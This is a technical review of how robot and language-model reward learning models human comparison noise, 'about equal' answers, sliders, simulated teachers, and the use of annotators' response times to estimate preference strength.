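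*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) scores a trajectory with a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The aim is to find the weights, which describe what a particular person wants. The score, called the reward, takes the place of utility, so Δ is the difference between two trajectories' rewards.

Suppose a robot arm can pass a glass in two ways. A cautious person gives speed a weight of 2 and distance a weight of 5, while a hurried person gives speed a weight of 4 and distance a weight of 2.

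| Trajectory | Speed | Distance from the glass | Cautious person's score | Hurried person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 m/s | 0.2 m | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Slow | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Under the logistic model with a noise scale of 1, the cautious person picks the slow trajectory 60% of the time and the hurried person 31% of the time. If the software initially assigns equal probability to the two types, seeing the user pick the slow trajectory raises the probability that the user is cautious from 50% to 66%.

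That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed noise. With a noise scale of 0.1, the same choice would raise the probability to over 99.9%. Setting the noise scale too low in software will therefore produce confident conclusions from what may have been a near-tie.

### Where the noise figures come from

A noise figure in this literature can be an assumption in the software that interprets people's answers, a setting used to generate artificial answers for a test, or, least often, a measurement of people.

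Bıyık and colleagues scale each feature to have a variance of 1 across random motions, use weights whose squares add up to 1, and set the noise scale to 1. If the features are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, this implies that a person picks the better of two random trajectories about 73% of the time. The researchers used these settings to generate answers from artificial users, and kept the same noise scale when they interpreted answers from real people, rather than estimating it from anyone's choices. Because the artificial users follow the software's assumptions, tests with them show how well a method works if those assumptions are right.

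### Questions people can answer

Robot software often chooses which options people compare, which can produce a dataset with many near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a person whose preferred robot speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the range, but only if they could tell the two speeds apart.

A popular method called volume removal favours pairs for which the software predicts that both answers are equally likely. Two identical trajectories meet this criterion exactly, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that no other pair can score higher. They recommend information gain instead, which is the uncertainty in the software's prediction minus the person's own uncertainty about the answer. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. An identical pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. A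 pair that splits the possible users into two equal groups, each sure of its answer, scores 1 − 0 = 1. The two ways of passing the glass score only about 0.06, because both kinds of person would often give either answer.

Fifteen participants compared motions of a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 compared motions of Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. In each task, they answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, and had to pick a trajectory every time. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also said more often that they couldn't tell the options apart when volume removal had chosen the pair, and this difference was statistically significant for the car and the ball-tosser.

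These ratings show which questions felt hard, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knew the participants' true weights. The wrong answers counted in the paper come from artificial users, whose mistakes follow from the logistic formula. The researchers also had participants rank the features by importance before they began, to make them more consistent, so their answers may have been less noisy than usual.

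### Sliders

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. In their model, the slider position is proportional to the utility difference Δ until the slider reaches either end. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and round the result to the nearest tenth.

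The main simulations set σ to 0.1. The user studies used 0.35, the value that best predicted some held-out answers from three pilot participants. If someone's preference calls for a slider position of 0.2, the model predicts that they will choose the wrong side less than 1% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 24% of the time when σ is 0.35.

The higher figure comes from people, but it reflects any errors in the reward formula as well as their inconsistency. Wilde and colleagues say that such a high estimate suggests the model may be inaccurate. Repeating some of the pilot questions would have separated inconsistency from errors in the formula.

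In the user studies, 18 people and then 14 others taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. They answered ten questions for each method, and the software then predicted their slider positions on ten more. The table gives the logarithm of the probability the software assigned to those ten answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| How the software chose its questions | Trained on sliders | Trained on choices with an "about equal" option |
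|---|---|---|
| At random (first study) | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| By information gain (second study) | −28.8 | −46.0 |

The software clearly learned more from sliders. But if these are natural logarithms, assigning equal probability to each of the slider's 21 positions would score −30.4, and even the best predictions scored only slightly better.

People rated the slider as harder to use than the three-way choice, with ease-of-use scores of 3.8 against 4.5 out of 5 in the first study and 3.6 against 4.6 in the second. They didn't rate it as more expressive, and they didn't clearly prefer the trajectories that the software learned from it.

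### What "about equal" measures

People give noisy answers when forced to choose between nearly equal options, so many systems let them decline. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, report that software that allowed for uncertain answers needed fewer questions than software that forced a choice, and was nearly as accurate. They designed the method for robots but tested it by asking users which of two lines was longer, because that question has a known answer. The test therefore provides evidence about perception, but little about how people judge motion.

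Holladay and colleagues also considered two labels for the extra button, "About equal" and "I am not sure", which could mean different things. Someone may be sure that two trajectories are equally good, or unsure because one is faster and the other safer or because they looked away. Liking two trajectories equally is also different from seeing no difference between them, since the routes themselves may be very different.

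Software usually treats all of these as evidence that Δ is small, and needs a threshold to say how small. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, a person picks a trajectory only if it seems better by more than δ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ)) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ)),

and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. With δ = 1, the value in their main simulations, people would answer "about equal" on 46% of exact ties, 38% of pairs with Δ = 1 and 22% of pairs with Δ = 2. At Δ = 1, they would pick the worse trajectory 12% of the time, compared with 27% if they had to choose.

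This is the same model that roughly fitted Duffy and Smith's indifference button for lines, with a margin of 0.38 times the noise scale. The robot simulations thus assume a margin more than twice as wide as the one people used for lines. Other models differ even more. Holladay and colleagues give the uncertain answer a weight of exp(−(Δ/ε)²), where ε is the threshold, which makes all three answers equally likely at a tie. Wilde and colleagues treat a three-way choice as a slider with only three positions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for preference-learning algorithms, includes an artificial user who always answers "equal" when Δ is below a fixed threshold.

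| Model or experiment | Where the figure comes from | "About equal" answers at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Smith, lines one pixel apart | Measured | 19% |
| Holladay and colleagues | Assumed | 33% |
| Bıyık and colleagues, δ = 1 | Simulated | 46% |
| Wilde and colleagues, σ = 0.35 | Assumed, with σ from a pilot | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated | 100% |

It is unknown how consistently people choose between two robot motions with a given utility difference. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared clips from two methods of producing robot demonstrations, on a scale from −100 to 100 with 0 for no preference. One method won 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those without a tie, which implies about 13% were ties. But the study paired clips at random, so the results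 don't show how people answer when two motions are nearly equal.

Software can learn the weights even when it doesn't know the threshold δ in advance. Bıyık and colleagues simulated users with values of δ from 0 to 2, and software that had to learn δ along with the weights did better than software that forced users to choose.

### Errors and reversals in people

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether people make more errors when two options are nearly tied. Labelers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and picked the robot that did better at a task such as running fast. With 60 pairs for each size of reward gap, labelers picked the clip with the higher simulator reward less often as the gap shrank.

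Δ comes from the simulator rather than from the labelers' choices, so the result isn't circular. But the labelers also wrote the paper, and their instructions described most of what the reward measures, including that they should choose the robot that had travelled further if the speeds were similar. The task was therefore closer to judging line lengths than to expressing a preference. With 60 pairs per gap, each match rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points or more in either direction.

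*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on taste. In the study, 31 people judged 25 pairs of trajectories in which a wheeled robot drove past a standing person. Everyone judged the same pairs three times: in a virtual-reality headset, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. Their answers in any two sessions matched on 67% to 69% of pairs, so people gave the same answer all three times on only about 52%.

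If the interface made no difference, 68% agreement would correspond to picking one's favourite about 80% of the time. But the interface probably did matter, because when people's answers changed, the path they chose on the screen tended to be shorter and straighter than the one they chose in the headset. A change in preference between interfaces can only lower agreement, so people would probably give the same answer more than 68% of the time if they used one interface twice, even without remembering their earlier answers.

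*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating questions unchanged. Each participant sees 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice, and the benchmark gives more weight to people whose answers are stable. However, its participants choose among proposed robot actions rather than comparing motions. The weighting also treats people who care little about the differences as unreliable, even if they pay full attention.

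### Simulated teachers

Testing an algorithm on real people is slow, so researchers often use simulated people, called teachers. Lee and colleagues start with a teacher that always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, then add one flaw at a time. They based none of these flaws on new human data, and they warn that each may not match real behaviour exactly.

| Teacher | Behaviour | Fit with human data |
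|---|---|---|
| Random ("Stoc") | Follows the logistic choice curve | Right general shape, but nobody measured the noise level |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on every pair | Poor |
| Indifferent ("Equal") | Always answers "equal" below a threshold | Poor for individuals, who use such a button only some of the time |
| Skipping | Declines if both clips score below a threshold | Plausible but untested here |
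| Short-sighted ("Myopic") | Gives later moments in a clip more weight | Plausible but untested here |

The mistaken teacher makes errors less often on near-ties, and more often on easy pairs, than the people in Duffy and Smith's two-line experiment did.

The random teacher's curve has the right shape, but its accuracy depends on the units of the reward and the length of the clip. Lee and colleagues add up the reward over every step. In a 50-step clip, an advantage of 0.1 per step gives Δ = 5, and the teacher picks the better clip 99.3% of the time. With an advantage of 0.01 per step, it does so 62% of the time. Doubling the clip's length doubles Δ, which is realistic only if people benefit fully from watching for longer.

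Mu and colleagues built a simulated teacher that chooses at random between two full trajectories when their total rewards differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average, and otherwise always answers correctly. The errors rightly fall on pairs with similar total rewards, but real accuracy rises gradually with the difference instead of jumping at a threshold.

The choice of teacher affects which algorithms look good. In Lee and colleagues' tests, algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, indifferent and skipping teachers but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. Tests with the mistaken teacher may exaggerate how badly an algorithm would do with real people, who seldom mislabel very easy pairs. Other results may be too optimistic. Lee and colleagues found that asking the questions the software was least sure about improved learning with the indifferent teacher, even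 though more of the answers were "equal". Mu and colleagues show that one common way of choosing such questions favours pairs of trajectories with similar rewards, many of which people would mislabel.

None of Lee and colleagues' teachers favours the first or second clip, so their tests can't show how an algorithm copes with position effects.

### Watching motion

A clip takes a fixed time to play, which makes response times hard to interpret. De Heuvel and colleagues played the two trajectories one after the other, without replays, and unlocked the buttons only when both had finished, so people who decided during the second clip still had to wait. Times measured from the start would mostly reflect the length of the clips. Times measured from when the buttons unlocked could still help identify hard choices, but would barely distinguish easy pairs from very easy ones.

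Comparing clips played in sequence also relies on memory. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) limits each question to three trajectories for this reason, and lets people save a favourite to watch again.

Replays would help with memory, but people can still miss important details. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared 36 pairs of clips of a robot arm moving cans, taking about 26 seconds per pair. One participant overlooked a small collision between a can and the table, and several noted that video doesn't show how hard the robot grips or pushes.

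Missed details add noise and also distort the estimated weights. Suppose two trajectories are equally good except for a collision that lowers the reward of one by 3. Viewers who notice the collision pick the better trajectory 95% of the time, while those who miss it do so half the time. If viewers notice half of such collisions, they pick the better trajectory 73% of the time overall. Fitting the logistic model to these choices would give an estimated penalty of about 1 for a collision, a third of its true value to the viewers.

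Lyu and colleagues built an interface that marks collisions and other key moments in robot trajectories, and compared it with a standard one in a study of 42 people who each judged 105 pairs. People using the new interface answered repeated pairs more consistently but took longer. In the drift-diffusion model, a higher boundary would produce both effects. Another possible explanation is that clearer evidence improved consistency, while the extra material took time to look at. Some people may also have tried harder to remember their earlier answers, because the interface displayed praise when they repeated an answer and a suggestion to take a break when they didn't.

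People may also judge trajectories by features that the formula leaves out. If someone dislikes a robot arm swinging near their face and the formula has no feature for that, their consistent preference will look like noise. Repeating the question would expose the mistake, because the person would keep giving the same answer, even though it has the lower calculated utility.

People's standards can change as they learn what the robot can do. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study first thought it essential that the robot not knock over a can, but changed how they prioritized collisions after seeing it pick up a fallen can. That person's early and late answers reflect different weights, even if each choice was easy at the time.

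Very short clips raise another problem, because viewers may judge where a motion is heading as well as what it achieves on screen. A robot that has just arrived next to its goal may have earned no reward yet. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) therefore sorts pairs of clips by the difference in reward earned during the clip and the difference in how much the robot's prospects improved. A pair can be a near-tie on one measure and an easy choice on the other. Clips from different stages of a task are especially hard to compare, such as one of an arm reaching for a door and one of it pulling the door open. *STAIR* (2025) includes its authors' labels of whether two clips came from the same stage. Researchers could also use such labels to separate mismatched pairs from true near-ties.

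## Learning preferences from choices and response times

Software that learns from people's comparisons usually records which option they chose and discards how long they took. This wastes information when almost everyone chooses the same option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The shop can't tell from the skips alone whether customers mildly dislike a product or would never consider buying it, but a customer who skips quickly probably dislikes it more than one who skips slowly.

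In the drift-diffusion model with k, b and σ equal to 1, accuracy barely rises between Δ = 2 and Δ = 4, but the mean decision time almost halves. A researcher would need about 450 choices at each value, but only about 20 decision times, to have an 80% chance of telling these two values of Δ apart.

### The choice-to-time ratio

Li and colleagues' method combines both kinds of data. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The evidence total's average end point is then b times the mean choice, and the formula for the mean decision time, rearranged, becomes

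mean choice / mean decision time = kΔ / b.

As the utility difference Δ grows, the mean choice levels off near 1, but the ratio of mean choice to mean response time keeps rising in proportion to Δ. At Δ = 2, for example, the ratio is 0.964/0.482 = 2.

| Utility difference Δ | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio | Ratio with 5 units of reading time left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
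| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 4 | 0.19 |

If utility is a weighted sum of features, as robot researchers often assume, a linear regression on these ratios estimates each weight multiplied by k/b. This is enough to rank the options for one person but not to compare people, because someone with twice the boundary has half the ratio at the same Δ.

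Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. Li and colleagues compare the information in a choice alone with the information in a choice and its decision time. By their measures, the two are equal at an exact tie, but adding the time multiplies the information by about 7 at Δ = 2 and by nearly 190 at Δ = 4. (Their proof guarantees a smaller gain because it uses the shortest mean decision time in the dataset for every pair.) The method is therefore better at separating clear preferences from overwhelming ones than at finding the better option in a near-tie.

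The ratio also relies on a constant boundary. If the boundary falls during a decision, slow choices end with less evidence than fast ones, and the ratio overstates weak preferences relative to strong ones. The boundary seemed to fall for most people in Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis of food choices.

### Reading time

The formula uses decision time, but measured response time also includes reading time when the options are text. The last column of the table gives the ratios when 5 units of reading time are left in the data. The ratios at Δ = 2 and Δ = 4 become 0.18 and 0.19, and the ratio cannot exceed 0.20 however strong the preference is. Reading takes up so much of the response time that the denominator hardly changes with Δ, so the ratio provides little more information than the choices alone.

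Subtracting an estimate of the reading time helps only if the estimate is very accurate. If reading takes 5 units, the ratio at Δ = 4 is 6.7 when a researcher subtracts 5.1 and 2.9 when the researcher subtracts 4.9.

Reading time also differs between pairs. Suppose a short pair takes 4 units to read and a long pair takes 6. If Δ = 2 for the short pair and Δ = 4 for the long one, the ratios are 0.22 and 0.16, so the weaker preference looks stronger.

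Random variation in reading time makes response times less informative, even if a researcher knows the average reading time exactly. If reading time has a standard deviation of 1 unit, telling Δ = 2 from Δ = 4 by response time takes about 310 decisions at each value instead of 20. That is not much better than the 450 needed with choices alone.

Reading two long responses can take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. In Duffy and Smith's two-line experiment, people spent about five seconds longer on the closest pairs than on the easiest. Five more seconds would add only about 1% to the 419 seconds. The slowdown for long responses could be larger, because annotators may reread passages when two responses seem equally good.

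### Simulations based on food choices

Li and colleagues tested their method with data from three experiments on food. In one, 42 people chose between gambles that each gave an equal chance of two foods. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times each. The third was the food-choice experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, which had 39 participants.

Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person and tested the software on choices and response times simulated from that model, not on the person's recorded answers. The software had a limited number of seconds to find the simulated person's favourite option. In all three datasets, it made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. A third version, which used only choices and concentrated on likely near-ties, where choices are most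 informative, did worst. It had to estimate which pairs were close, and close pairs take longer to answer.

These results show how well the method works for people who behave as the model assumes, with realistic values for their preferences and caution, but they don't test whether people actually behave that way.

The software did about equally well when it used total response times, without subtracting non-decision time. But the options were snacks, which people take little time to look at. The fitted non-decision times averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds, about a third of the mean decision time that the average boundaries imply for a tie. With 0.36 units of non-decision time left in, the ratios at Δ = 2 and Δ = 4 are 1.1 and 1.6, which are too low but still clearly different. The finding is therefore weak evidence that non-decision time can be ignored when the options are text, which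 takes longer to read.

### One label per pair

Li and colleagues average the choices and decision times over several answers to the same pair before dividing one average by the other, but most pairs of language-model responses get only a few labels. Dividing each choice by its own decision time and then averaging the ratios gives the wrong value, because very fast decisions produce very large ratios. In the worked example, the average ratio is 0.89 instead of 0.5 when Δ = 0.5, and 2.93 instead of 2 when Δ = 2.

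The alternative is to train a model on many pairs at once. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) fits the ratio of mean choice to mean response time in this way. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) first trains one model to predict the mean decision time for each pair, then uses its predictions to estimate the utility difference.

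Let c be the choice, coded +1 or −1, m the predicted mean decision time and r the estimated utility difference, with k and b equal to 1. A simple approach is to choose r to minimise the average of (c − rm)². Errors in m then directly cause errors in r. For example, if the true utility difference Δ is 2 and m is 20% too high, r is 1.67.

Sawarni and colleagues add a correction based on the recorded decision time t and a rough first estimate r₀, which can come from choices alone. They minimise the average of

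(c − (t − m)r₀ − rm)².

If recorded times tend to be shorter than predicted, the extra term raises the estimate of r. If m is 20% too high and r₀ is 20% too low, at 1.6, the new estimate is 1.93, close to the true value of 2. The remaining error is proportional to the error in m multiplied by the error in r₀, so two moderate errors produce a small one. The estimate is exact if either m or r₀ is correct.

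The correction protects against poor predictions of the recorded times, but it does not solve the problem of reading time. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text and argue that an error in it has only a second-order effect on their estimates, but the formula contradicts this. If reading time remains in the recorded times, the model learns to include it in m. The extra time then cancels in t − m, so nothing corrects m where it multiplies r. With 5 units of reading time, r is 0.18 at Δ = 2, as before. Even 0.1 units would lower r by 17%.

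Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times in their experiments. For one test, they took text prompts and images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, but they used an existing scoring model to set the utilities and a drift-diffusion model to generate both the choices and the times. Their method estimated utilities more accurately than the simple time-based approach or a method that used choices alone.

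A further simulation with 2,000 pairs suggests that most of the improvement in picking options comes from using response times at all, and that the correction mainly improves the estimates of how much better one option is. At the highest boundary tested, the utility lost by picking the wrong option from new pairs was 0.376 with choices alone, 0.317 with the simple approach and 0.309 with the correction. The mean squared error was 20.2, 13.2 and 10.1, respectively.

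### Annotators with different preferences

So far, we have assumed that all annotators have the same utility difference for a given pair. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators prefer A by 1 and the other 40% prefer B by 2. On average, B is better by 0.2, but annotators choose A 53.6% of the time. The group's choice-to-time ratio is 0.11, which also implies that A is better.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by giving each choice a weight that depends on its decision time. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3.0. The weight falls to 1.0 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit and almost zero after 2. They prove that the average of the weighted choices equals the average utility difference, whatever mix of preferences the annotators have. The result holds even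 if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

The method assumes that all annotators have the same boundary. If their boundaries differed, it could confuse a careful person with a strong preference with a hasty person with a weak one. It also depends heavily on the fastest decisions, which would be hidden if reading time were not subtracted from response times. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on recorded choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, but not on text. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times to learn differing preferences, but it averages over several annotators and assumes that they share the same preferences.

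### Ranking times within groups

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of response times, not their lengths. It groups labels whose times should be comparable, such as those from one annotator, and assumes only that quicker choices within a group reflect stronger preferences.

Take a group of two comparisons. Let s₁ be the utility difference that the model estimates in favour of the chosen option in the quicker one, and s₂ the same for the slower one. Training raises

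exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

This is the probability of a ranking in which the quicker comparison comes first, the slower one second and an imaginary exact tie last. It is 0.49 if s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, but only 0.22 if the values are swapped, so training tends to assign the larger difference to the quicker choice. If a group has only one comparison, only the last fraction remains, which is the ordinary logistic choice curve.

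Adding the same reading time to every comparison leaves the ranking unchanged, which is an advantage over the ratio. But variation in reading time makes the ranking less reliable. In the worked example, a tie takes longer than a choice with Δ = 4 about 90% of the time when reading time is constant, but 67% of the time when it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and response times, in groups that represented annotators of different speeds. When choices and times followed the utility difference without noise, the method needed 61% of the data to match the accuracy of the standard method, which uses only choices. It needed about 83% when a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times.

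On drift-diffusion data, ResponseRank needed the groups to outperform the standard method. It predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the standard method. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the times together, ignoring differences in speed, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Shuffling the times at random gave 67.2%.

### Real annotation times

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons of language-model responses that includes the time spent on each comparison. It has 10,461 response pairs, with four labels per pair, from 227 annotators. For each pair, they trained a model on one randomly chosen label. They grouped the times by annotator and text length, and ranked at most two comparisons at a time to limit the effect of noise. They repeated the experiment with other measures of preference strength and scored every model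 on RewardBench 2, a separate test of how well models judge responses.

| What ranked the comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard method) | 52.6 |
| Annotation time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Annotator's own strength rating | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Real response times were no more useful than random numbers, and the model did worse with them than without them. On new MultiPref comparisons, response times and random order also gave almost identical results (72.4% and 72.2%).

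Agreement gave a clear improvement, which shows the ranking method can work on text when it has a good measure of strength. But agreement requires four labels per pair, while the standard method in this comparison used only one. The improvement from strength ratings was too small to distinguish from chance.

Correlations in the data help explain the failure. Within a typical annotator's labels, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. A correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, whereas line difference explained 7% to 8% of the variation in log response time in Duffy and Smith's experiment. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation to −0.05, so the −0.08 arose partly because annotators took longer over long responses and agreed less about them.

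These correlations probably understate how closely response time tracks the strength of an individual's preference. An annotator can have a strong preference and choose quickly on a pair that divides everyone else, and agreement among four people is a rough measure. The method also discards tie labels, which made up 26% of the total and presumably included many of the near-ties.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the dataset's extra questions obscured the signal, because the recorded response times included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and giving reasons. That is plausible, but extra questions don't always take long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, a procedure in which annotators also marked passages they liked and disliked took only 36 seconds longer than a simple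 choice. Reading time may therefore obscure the signal more than the extra questions do, and a simpler form would not remove reading time.

### What to record

In real text labelling, response time has so far shown only a very weak relation to preference strength, and it has not improved what a model learns. This evidence comes from one dataset with poorly isolated decision times, so it doesn't rule out that better measurements would help. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't record response times.

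A better test would ask for the choice before any other question and record when each response appeared, when the annotator finished reading it and when they chose. It would also record the annotator's identity, the order and length of the responses, and any pauses. Showing the responses one at a time would only partly separate reading from deciding, because people can decide before they finish the second response. Li and colleagues suggest eye tracking to check whether people are paying attention, and it could also show when they go back to compare passages.

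The test also needs a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on response time. Researchers could get one by repeating pairs a few days later and checking how often the choices agree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, agreement was about 15 percentage points lower after slight preferences than after strong ones. If agreement differed as much between slow and fast choices, a researcher would need about 300 repeated pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many as that study had.

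MultiPref would allow another check because four people labelled each pair. A researcher could adjust each label's time for the annotator's usual speed, then compare annotators on the same pair so that differences in text length cancel out. If response time tracks preference strength, an annotator who was unusually slow on a pair should disagree with the other three more often.
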